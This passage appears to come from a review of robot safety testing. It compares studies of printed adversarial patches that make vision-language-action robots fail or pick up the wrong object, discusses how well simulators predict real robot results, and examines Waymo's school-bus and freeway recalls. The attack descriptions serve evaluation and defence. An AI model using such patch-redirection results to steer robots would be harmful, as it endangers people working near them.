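Xiaofei Wang and colleagues provide the clearest physical comparison. They ran two tasks on a real arm, each 50 times without a patch and 50 times with an 18-centimetre printed patch facing the overhead camera. Success fell from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second, relative drops of 83% and 86%. Chance can't plausibly explain these results, since the 95% confidence interval for the loss on the first task runs from about 45 to 75 percentage points. Physical attacks on VLA models can therefore be very effective. But the researchers held the patch at a favourable angle to a fixed camera,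 and the attacker needed some information from inside the model.

*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) uses a stricter measure. The robot was told to pick up a toy bee, and the attack succeeded only if it picked up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials, and when told to pick up the watch, it did so in 93.3% of trials. The new attack succeeded in 8 of 15 trials and an older one in 4 of 15. Clumsiness is unlikely to explain why the robot picked up the watch eight times, so printed patches probably can redirect it. There is less evidence that the new attack is better than the older one, because two equally good attacks would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

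*When Robots Obey the Patch* describes three trials on a real robot, in which patches in different positions made every task fail. A robot that fails 40% of the time without a patch would fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

| Study | Physical trials | Success without attack | Result with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | 100 | Only tasks that had worked | 43% failed |
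| Li and colleagues, patch | 200 (unclear whether per attack) | Not given in main text | 42.5% failed |
| Yang and colleagues | Not stated | 43.2% (RDT), 60.2% (Pi0) | 17.6% and 28.4% succeeded |
| Xiaofei Wang and colleagues | 50 per condition and task | 72% and 58% | 12% and 8% succeeded |
| *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks* | 15 per condition | 100% | 53.3% picked the attacker's object |

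Ranking the attacks by the last column would make no sense, because the robots, tasks and definitions of success all differ.

Other studies have no physical results. Xu and colleagues tested only in LIBERO, as did Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025). In *When Alignment Fails*, the latter group attacked OpenVLA through both its images and its instructions and reported failure rates above 60%. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) tests patches attached to task objects on five robot policies in closed loop, which helps to show whether an attack transfers between models, but not whether it transfers to a real robot.

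### What a harmless patch does

A harmless object can disrupt a robot too, much as plain white paper lowered the detection rate in Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase test. Some of the simulated studies measured this by replacing the adversarial patch with random noise of the same size. These are the failure rates for the suite with the longest tasks:

| Study and model | No patch | Random noise | Adversarial patch |
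|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA | 46.3% | 48.4% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 48.1% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 4.9% | 28.1% | 86.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, π0 | 40.8% | 51.9% | 70.7% |

In Xu and colleagues' test of OpenVLA, the adversarial patch raised the failure rate by 52 percentage points, and random noise alone raised it by 27. In Taowen Wang and colleagues' test of the same model on the same suite, the adversarial patch raised it by 54 points and random noise by only two. Placement may explain the difference. Taowen Wang and colleagues chose positions that did not cover the robot or any objects, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover something important.

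A control result from one study therefore can't replace a missing control in another. Yang and colleagues did not test a plain sphere of the same size, so nobody knows how much of the damage came from the pattern on theirs. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues likewise compared their printed patch with no patch, rather than with a harmless print. The drop was so large that the adversarial pattern probably caused much of it, but their test didn't measure how much.

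The right fix depends on whether an adversarial pattern caused the failure or an ordinary poster would have caused it too. If an ordinary poster causes half the failures, a filter that detects adversarial patterns won't prevent those failures, and they will also occur in workplaces where nobody is attacking the robot.

### Effects that outlast the patch

Removing a patch restores the camera image but does not return the arm, or anything it has moved, to its earlier position. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured in simulation how much this matters. They let a digital patch disturb the robot for up to two seconds after the patch first clearly affected the robot's actions, then removed it and let the same policy continue.

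In the suite with the longest tasks, the robot completed 36.2% of the tasks after the attack patch disturbed it for two seconds. It completed 95.7% after a patch of random noise. With no patch it completed all of them, because the comparison used only rollouts that succeed when undisturbed.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the robot recovered less often from the adversarial patch than from noise because the patch pushed the arm further off course. They disturbed the robot's actions directly, by the same amount as the patch had at each point but in random directions, and the robot recovered 89.9% of the time. When the disturbance kept to one random direction for the whole rollout, the robot recovered 87.0% of the time. So neither the size of the errors nor their consistency explains the low recovery rate with the patch, and the team did not identify the cause.

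With a patch, the robot spent an average of 8.9 steps touching things in the scene, compared with 0.5 without one. The damage was not strictly permanent, since no object left the workspace and every failed rollout ended because time ran out.

A defence therefore has to act quickly. The team also trained the model to cope with patches and switched to the trained version partway through an attack. When they switched after 0.4 seconds, the trained model completed 47.4% of the tasks. When they switched after two seconds, it completed 20.5%, compared with 7.7% for the original model. The patch stayed in view throughout, so the fall reflects the later switch, not the removal of the patch.

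*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) seems to show the opposite on a real robot arm. When the researchers put a printed patch in view, the arm moved to a certain position and stopped. It resumed its task of putting a slice of bread in a basket when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put the patch back.

Both results can be right. An arm that stops and waits may disturb little else in the scene, so the policy can carry on from a familiar position. The attack in Wu and colleagues' study made the robot keep acting wrongly. Its effects also took time to develop. In another suite, the robot still recovered 96.8% of the time if the patch disappeared as soon as it began to have an effect, but only 39.3% of the time if it disappeared after two seconds. The demonstration on the real arm involved one task, and it doesn't show how often a robot could recover from other attacks.

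Repeating Wu and colleagues' experiment on a real robot would be difficult, because nobody can return a real scene to exactly the same state. Physical tests would need many repeated attempts instead. Even in simulation, the standard way of saving a scene left out details of the controller, the camera image and the furniture, and the team had to add them before a restored rollout would match the original.

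### What a sound physical test would report

A sound test would run the robot from the same starting positions under three conditions: with nothing added, with a harmless object, and with an adversarial object. The harmless object should have the same size, shape and position as the adversarial one, so that only the pattern differs. Switching between conditions throughout the day would keep changes in lighting or gripper wear from affecting one condition more than another.

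Matching the starting positions also shows how individual rollouts change. Suppose a robot succeeds in 36 of 50 clean rollouts, 30 of 50 with a harmless object, and 12 of 50 with the patch. The object lowers the success rate by 12 percentage points, and the adversarial pattern lowers it by another 36. The matched rollouts show whether the patch also turned some failures into successes, which can't be seen from the totals alone. Running the clean condition twice would show how often the result changes by chance. A test that keeps only tasks the robot completed once doesn't measure this.

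Fifty rollouts per condition are enough to detect a collapse like the one Xiaofei Wang and colleagues found, but too few to detect subtler effects. At a success rate of around 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 20 points either way. Narrowing it to five points would take about 770 rollouts per condition if the researchers treated the rollouts as independent. Matching the starting positions across conditions could reduce that number, depending on how similar the paired results are.

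The test should also record harm, which task failure measures badly. An arm that freezes and an arm that swings into a person both fail their task. If an arm knocks over a glass and then completes its task, the attack counts as a failure. Taowen Wang and colleagues warn that the erratic movements in their physical trials could endanger people, but they report only the rate of failed tasks. Useful measures would be the arm's speed, the force of any contact, dropped or damaged objects, and movements into areas reserved for people.

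Delays can matter as well. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues scored simulated attacks both by failures alone and by a measure that gives partial credit for slowing the robot down. One older attack made the robot fail in only 12.0% of rollouts on the longest tasks but scored 73.3% on the second measure, because it used up about 70% of the robot's spare time on average in the rollouts that still succeeded. A delay like that might only mean that a packing robot fills fewer boxes, but a robot working beside a moving conveyor belt could act too late and hit the next item.

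Real robots may also have limits on speed and force, or zones they can't enter, which work independently of the VLA model. Testers should report which of these were active. A patch that makes the model command a violent movement is less dangerous if the controller blocks the movement, so a test with the limits switched off would overstate the danger to people near a robot that normally has them on.

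## How well simulated trials predict ordinary robot performance

Most of the attacks on VLA models have results only from simulation, so it matters how closely a simulated robot's performance matches a real one's, even without an attack. Researchers check this with a paired design, in which they run several policies on the same tasks in simulation and on a real robot, then compare the scores.

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020), an early paired study of robots that navigate through buildings, found that simulated agents had learned to exploit a quirk of the simulator that let them slide along a wall after bumping into it. A real robot tends to get stuck instead. After the simulator was tuned, its scores predicted real performance much better.

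Robot arms are harder to simulate because they have to touch and move things. In 2024 Li, Hsu and colleagues published SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes, and used it to show that simulation could rank policies for real arms. They also introduced one of the two measures that later studies use.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose there are $N$ policies, and policy $i$ has a success rate of $R_i$ on the real robot and $S_i$ in simulation. The Pearson correlation coefficient is

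$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages over all policies. It is 1 if the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, about 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

SIMPLER's measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), looks at the order of the policies:

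$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

The bold 1 equals one if simulation and reality disagree about whether policy $i$ is worse than policy $j$, and zero otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real performance among these disagreements, then averages the gaps across policies. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally in reality therefore adds little to the score, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

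Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates are right. Here are four policies in two imaginary simulators:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% | 82% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 84% |
| C | 70% | 35% | 66% |
| D | 60% | 30% | 64% |
| Pearson $r$ | | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average error | | 37.5 points | 5 points |

Simulator X halves every success rate, so it scores perfectly on both measures. But it predicts that policy A will fail 55% of the time, when A actually fails 10% of the time. Simulator Y ranks A and B in the wrong order and scores worse on both measures, but its predicted failure rates are much closer to the real ones. X is therefore better for choosing a policy, while Y is better for estimating how often the chosen policy will fail.

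If a developer knew that a simulator always halved the success rate, they could double its results to estimate the real rate. But they can only find that factor by running real trials, and it may be different for the next task.

The correlation also depends on which policies are in the test. Suppose a simulator's success rates equal the real ones plus random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, $r$ will be about 0.95, but if their standard deviation is only 5 points, $r$ will be about 0.45. Adding a few very bad policies to a study can therefore raise its correlation without improving the simulator.

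### Rebuilding a real scene from video

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a simulated copy of a scene from a two-to-five-minute video. It turns the video into many small coloured discs, which a virtual camera can view from any angle. SIMPLER pasted its simulated robot over a photograph of the background, so it could not supply images for the moving wrist camera that many VLA robots rely on.

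The team tested four VLA models (an appendix lists a fifth, another version of π0) on six tasks, such as putting a roll of tape into a container. They ran each model on each task 50 times in simulation and 20 times on a real robot, giving partial credit for completing some of the steps. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 across tasks and was never below 0.81. Jain and colleagues write that a high correlation with a low MMRV indicates a "well-calibrated" simulation, but simulator X shows that this combination can also occur when every failure rate is badly wrong.

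The same policies were also scored on LIBERO, the benchmark used for most of the simulated attacks on VLA models. Nearly all of them succeeded 90% to 95% of the time there, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to very good. LIBERO scores therefore didn't show which policies worked better in ordinary use, which is a reason for caution about using them to predict which policy would cope best with an attack.

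PolaRiS's high correlation depends on training each policy for another 1,000 steps before the simulated rollouts, on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data comes from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so the policies do not practise the test tasks. Without this extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately, and with too much of it, the correlation fell again.

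The extra training helps because the policies are sensitive to small differences between real and simulated images. One policy's performance did not drop when the team gave it real images and simulated the arm's motion, but it dropped by about 25% when they gave it simulated images and used the arm's real motion. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' experiments with a model car, differences in the images also mattered more than differences in the physics.

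The drawback is that the simulated score comes from a slightly altered copy of the policy. That may be acceptable for comparing ordinary performance, but it is a bigger problem for testing attacks, because the extra training might also change how the policy reacts to an adversarial patch.

### Why two teams got such different results from PolaRiS

*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also rebuilds scenes from video, but tests policies without extra training on simulated data. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues ran five policies on four easier tasks and three policies on three harder ones, with 25 rollouts per policy and task in each setting. For the harder tasks, they first trained the policies on 50 real demonstrations per task. The correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV averaged 0.018.

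They then ran the same policies in PolaRiS. The average correlation was about 0.31, far below the 0.9 that PolaRiS's developers had reported. Each success rate in the table below is an average over the policies tested on that task.

| Task | Real success | SimFoundry success | SimFoundry $r$ | PolaRiS success | PolaRiS $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Dishware | 80.0% | 32.7% | 0.883 | 2.7% | 0.500 |
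| Store Marker | 46.7% | 8.0% | 0.915 | 1.3% | 0.822 |
| Throw Away Trash | 22.7% | 1.3% | 0.910 | 0% | Undefined |
| Serve Fruits | 24.8% | 29.6% | 0.960 | 12.8% | 0.480 |
| Cup in Bowl | 89.6% | 74.4% | 0.907 | 49.6% | −0.396 |
| Marker in Cup | 67.2% | 64.8% | 0.995 | 4.8% | 0.512 |
| Clear Table | 12.8% | 20.8% | 0.810 | 3.2% | −0.037 |

The most likely explanation is that Ranawaka and colleagues left out the extra training. PolaRiS's developers had found that the correlation was poor without it. Ranawaka and colleagues tried a version of one policy, π0.5, that the developers had given the extra training, and it succeeded more often. They excluded it from the comparison because they wanted to test policies as they were.

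Other differences may have contributed. Ranawaka and colleagues built their own PolaRiS scenes for different tasks and counted only complete successes. On the harder tasks, almost every rollout in PolaRiS failed, so the policies' scores hardly differed. Partial credit, which the original study used, might have preserved some of the difference between them.

The two results are therefore compatible. The 0.9 comes from using PolaRiS as its developers recommend, and the 0.31 comes from using it without retraining the policy. A buyer who is testing a finished robot may well be unable or unwilling to retrain the policy. Neither paper shows which system would predict better if both teams used the extra training on the same tasks.

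### Right order, wrong rates

SimFoundry's results show that simulated success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far too low. On the four easier tasks, the policies succeeded 49% of the time on the real robot and 47% in simulation. On the three harder tasks, they succeeded 50% of the time on the real robot but only 14% in simulation. The average correlation between simulated and real results was almost the same for both groups, at 0.92 and 0.90, so a reader could not tell from it which group's simulated success rates were accurate.

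On Stack Dishware, for example, π0 succeeded in every real rollout but in only 34% of simulated ones, yet the MMRV for that task is a perfect 0. No single conversion factor would correct the simulated rates, since π0's success rate on Marker in Cup was 40% in both settings.

Some of the correlations are also based on very few successes. Only one of the 75 simulated rollouts of Throw Away Trash succeeded. π0.5 had that success and was also the best policy on the real robot, so $r$ was 0.910. If π0 had had the success instead, $r$ would have been −0.10, and if GR00T N1.6 had, −0.81. PolaRiS's best result in the comparison, 0.822 on Store Marker, also comes from a single success.

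Even with many successes, three policies are too few for a strong test of how well a simulator ranks them, because a random order would be correct one time in six.

Ranawaka and colleagues raised the average correlation on the harder tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated robot partway through. On Store Marker, for instance, the robot has to open a drawer, put a marker in it and close it. With the drawer already open, the three policies' simulated success rates rose from 4%, 20% and 0% to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real rates of 48%, 60% and 32%. But the real robots had to do the whole task, so the rates agree partly because an easier task made up for a simulator that was too hard. Starting partway through is more useful for finding which step causes the trouble.

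### The same success in a different way

X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of 44 simulated tasks. It reports a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.84 for progress scores, which give partial credit, and 0.74 for complete successes.

The company calculated these correlations across eight tasks for a single policy, so they measure something different from those for PolaRiS and SimFoundry. A high $r$ means that tasks that were hard for the real robot also tended to be hard in simulation. It does not show that simulation can be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones. With only eight tasks, the correlations are also very uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from roughly 0.33 to 0.97.

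The recordings of individual rollouts are more informative than the correlation. In one task, the robot put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real rollouts and 80% of simulated ones. Although these rates are fairly close, the real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated robot needed about ten tries in the rollout the company describes. Nearly every simulated rollout of this task involved repeated attempts.

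Letting a robot retry can hide a large error in the simulator. If a robot has ten tries and each has an independent 15% chance of success, it will succeed at least once about 80% of the time. Its success rate is then about 20 percentage points below a perfect robot's for the whole task, but 85 points below for each attempt.

Another task was to place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The real robot succeeded 70% of the time, and the simulated one never did. When the simulated robot fumbled the glasses, their legs could fold, leaving them in a position that the policy couldn't handle. A clumsy first attempt could therefore make the robot fail, whereas in the spoon task it caused only a short delay.

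An evaluator who also recorded the number of attempts or the time taken would have noticed the problem with the spoon. Similarly, an adversarial patch that spoils some of the robot's attempts might barely change the simulated success rate if the robot can keep trying, but cause many failures in a workplace where it has only one chance.

### Simulators learned from video

A physics simulator uses objects' shapes, masses and friction to calculate how they move. A learned world simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of a robot. It predicts the next camera image from the robot's recent images and actions. The robot's policy then chooses an action based on the predicted image, and the cycle repeats.

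In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained such a network for each task on about 600 recordings, which took one person around six hours to collect. They then tested four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks, including routing a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements in the learned simulator and in reality.

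Simulated and real scores had a strong positive correlation on all four tasks. On three of them, the policies tended to score slightly higher in simulation than in reality, the opposite of the error on SimFoundry's harder tasks. Overestimating performance is the worse error in a safety test because it creates false confidence.

Two features of the design probably made the result look better. The team included policies from earlier in training, which widened the spread of scores. They also drew the 20 starting arrangements from those the network had been trained on, so the test did not show how well the network predicts unfamiliar ones.

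In a broader test, Jain and colleagues ran their policies in Ctrl-World, another learned simulator. It often generated false details when the robot touched an object, and it ranked some policies clearly wrongly, with an MMRV of 0.22. A learned simulator trained on one task in one laboratory may be much more reliable than one meant to cover many scenes.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

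Simulated success rates can be wrong even when the ranking is right, but a developer can estimate the error and subtract it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called prediction-powered inference.

The developer runs $N$ simulated trials and also $n$ paired trials, each of which tests the same policy in the same situation once on the real robot and once in simulation. Let $Y_i$ be the real result of pair $i$, $f_i$ its simulated result, and $f_j$ the result of simulated trial $j$ from the larger set. The estimate of the real success rate is

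$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average over the simulated trials. The second is the average amount by which the real robot did better or worse than the simulated one.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 800 of 1,000 simulated trials (0.80). In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 33 times in reality (0.66) and 41 times in simulation (0.82). The simulator overstates the success rate by 0.16, so the corrected estimate is 0.80 + (0.66 − 0.82) = 0.64.

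If the situations in both sets are a random sample of those the developer cares about, this estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator makes it less precise. When the simulated trials are separate from the pairs, its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}$$

where $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is the variance of the difference within a pair, and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the simulated results. The first term depends on how often the two results in a pair disagree. Suppose the 50 pairs came out like this:

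| | Simulated success | Simulated failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 32 | 1 | 33 |
| Real failure | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Total | 41 | 9 | 50 |

The results disagree in 10 of 50 pairs, so $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is 0.20 − 0.16², or about 0.174. The variance of the estimate is 0.174/50 + 0.16/1,000, which gives a standard error of 6.0 percentage points, compared with 6.7 points from the 50 real trials alone. The developer would need about 62 real trials to match the corrected estimate without the simulator, so the simulator saves about 12 real trials.

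Running a million simulated trials instead of a thousand would reduce the standard error only from 6.0 to 5.9 points. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs, and only more pairs or a better simulator can reduce it.

### When the simulator adds nothing

Even with unlimited simulated trials, the correction improves on averaging the real trials alone only if $\sigma^2_{Y-f}$ is smaller than $\sigma^2_Y$, the variance of the real results. If the real and simulated results in the example had the same totals but were otherwise unrelated, the standard error would be 8.7 points, compared with 6.7 from the real trials alone.

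The condition can also be written in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the real and simulated results:

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\,\sigma_Y}$$

If both sets of results vary equally, $\rho$ has to be above 0.5. This correlation is calculated across individual trials of one policy, while the correlations for PolaRiS and SimFoundry are calculated across the average scores of different policies. A simulator can rank policies very well without predicting which of a policy's trials will fail.

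Badithela and colleagues found cases where simulated trials predicted real performance well and cases where they didn't. They used 60 pairs of simulated and real trials per test, and gave partial credit when the robot grasped an object but didn't place it correctly.

| Policy and test | Correlation within pairs | Variance of real results | Variance of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, many objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
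| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

The simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% in the first test and over 20% in the second, but not at all in the third. The robot's average score in the third test was 0.983, so there were very few failures, and the simulator did not predict them.

This is discouraging for safety testing. A robot that is nearly ready for sale should rarely fail, so finding its failures could take thousands of uneventful real trials. Its developer would most like to use simulation to avoid those trials, but simulation can help only if the simulated robot's rare failures occur in the same situations as the real robot's.

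The experiments also didn't fully meet the method's main condition. The pairs used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulated trials used other objects from an online library. For π0 with four starting positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. The formula therefore gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the robot's average real score was 0.825. That estimate could be fair for a wider range of objects, but it is nearly 0.05 too low for the objects the team tested. The team acknowledges that the real objects only approximate the intended range, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

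### Rare failures, people and attacks

All these comparisons took place in fairly ordinary conditions. X2Real's paired trials, for example, used eight tasks, mostly with rigid objects, in a single booth with matched lighting. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the strongest policy's simulated success rate fell from 53.9% in familiar settings to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones, but the paired trials can't show whether a real robot's success rate would fall as much.

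They are also far too small to check rare failures. If a real robot did something dangerous once in 200 rollouts on average, 25 rollouts would miss it 88% of the time. A simulator that never produced this failure would then appear to match reality perfectly.

Predicting whether a robot is safe around people would require different evidence, because task scores don't measure harm. PolaRiS uses default contact settings and lets users estimate each object's mass, while SimFoundry uses a vision-language model to estimate mass and friction. These values may be accurate enough to predict whether the robot will lift a cup, but the force of a collision depends on them much more directly, and nobody measured that force in these trials.

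An attack can change a simulator's error as well as the robot's behaviour. In Stocco and colleagues' model-car study, the error changed direction. A learned simulator also has to predict how a patch will look from each new angle, even if its training recordings contain nothing similar.

A developer therefore can't apply a correction from ordinary trials to trials under attack. Suppose the robot in the worked example succeeds in 50% of simulated trials with a printed patch in view. Subtracting the same 16 points would suggest a real success rate of 34%. But the true rate could be 60% if the real camera blurs the patch enough to weaken it, or 10% if real lighting strengthens it. To measure the true rate, the developer would have to repeat the paired trials with the patch in front of the real robot.

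## Failures recorded in deployed vehicles and robots

A few dozen paired trials are very unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million miles. A large fleet can reveal such a failure because it drives far enough and meets situations that no tester thought to set up. But nobody controls the conditions, and many failures go unrecorded.

One of the most detailed public records concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the investigation *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By then Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week.

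### How the cars came to pass school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (a small stop sign that swings out from the side). NHTSA's investigation of Waymo began with a media report from Atlanta. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from NHTSA to Waymo, describes a driverless car that came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children who were getting off, and drove around the bus.

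Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on.

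These cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had presumably detected it before a later part of the system overrode the correct response. A test of bus detection alone would therefore have given false confidence. Separate tests of the two features might have too, because the fault appeared only when they were combined. In Wang and colleagues' stop-sign simulation, by contrast, the detector often missed the sign, but the rest of the system still stopped the car.

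Waymo's recall report doesn't describe any tests of the August release. The company writes only that it deployed the later fix after "successful validation".

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. The company only later recognised this as the first known case of the fault. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Waymo installed corrected software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, when every car already had the fix. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

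*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, so the district had its own evidence of illegal passes. A district without cameras could have had just as many illegal passes and recorded almost none.

### Whether the fix worked

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, the school district's lawyers counted 19 times that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place, and in one a student was still in the road.

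Some of those five passes may have involved cars without the fix, because Waymo began installing it on 5 November and needed 12 days to reach every car. The passes therefore don't prove that the fix failed, but the letter does show that Waymo's assurance was premature.

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Ekbatani reports that the district's transport director said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. Waymo may not have meant this as a pass-or-fail test. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a spokesperson described work with the district as "collaborative data collection" on light patterns.

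By mid-January the district had counted 24 passes, five more than in the November letter. The earlier average was about 1.5 a week. At that rate, there would have been seven or eight more passes if the buses ran for about five of the eight weeks in between, allowing for holidays. Even if the fix had done nothing, there would be five or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. The fix didn't end the problem, and these counts are too small to show whether it reduced it.

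The best-documented case of a car passing a school bus after the fix seems to have had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were extended.

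Correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented that answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one open question is why the car needed to query the assistant. But the deployed system clearly includes the assistant. A test of the driving software alone would miss this kind of failure, and a test with an assistant who knows about the test might miss it too.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. That majority doesn't show that the fix had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the installation was complete, so if incidents had continued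 at a steady rate, most would eventually fall after the fix.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This may reflect a real improvement, but a citation requires someone to record a car illegally passing a school bus and act on it, and few school buses run in summer. Outsiders can't check the claim against NHTSA's total because the regulator marks that figure confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

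### Comparing the cars with human drivers

Human drivers pass school buses too. On 12 January, five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's cameras now record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo said it believed the November update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

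Checking that requires knowing how often the cars encounter a stopped bus. At 1.5 passes a week over a 36-week school year, Waymo would account for about 54 of the 7,000 passes, or 0.8%. Its cars passed illegally less often than the average driver before the fix only if they made up more than 0.8% of the traffic that meets Austin's stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the public counts of violations don't include that number.

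Waymo's spokesperson responded to the criticism in Austin by saying that its cars have "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians compared to human benchmarks", or about 92% fewer. This is the company's own figure, and interpreting it requires knowing how many miles the cars drove, what counted as an injury crash, and which human drivers were in the benchmark. Drivers on quiet suburban roads would be a poor benchmark for taxis in city centres. Human drivers also leave some minor crashes unreported, which makes them look safer than they are.

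The figure can be right even if the vehicles have a repeatable fault around school buses. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions from the fault, so the illegal passes add nothing to the crash rate. Even a few collisions would barely change it. Suppose human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 48 crashes over the distance a fleet has driven, and the fleet did so in four. If the school-bus fault caused one more, the fleet would still have about 90% fewer such crashes than human drivers.

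An average over all miles can therefore hide a serious problem in a rare situation. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and an ordinary one may reasonably care most about the average, but a school district cares about the few minutes a day when children are crossing in front of a bus. Illegal passes are more informative about that danger than crashes, because they are far more frequent and reveal it before anyone is hurt.

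Austin's transport director attributes the fall in illegal passes since 2024 to fewer repeat offenders, which suggests that some human drivers learn from a fine. Fining a company doesn't fix a software fault, which affects every car with the same version until the company corrects it. But the correction can then reach thousands of cars within days.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

In a second case, six Waymo cars failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp in Phoenix and drove past them into construction zones, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

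On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane by driving between the cones that marked it. Waymo said the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June with new software.

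These 13 entries fell on only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the entries are not 13 independent pieces of evidence about how often the fault occurs.

The April measures dealt largely with planned closures, but the May entries followed a different pattern. A company can fix the failure it has seen and still leave a related one. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports another recall in November, after Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Waymo had no final fix then and was keeping its cars off freeways. If that account is right, the June update didn't solve the wider problem either.

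### What the record leaves out

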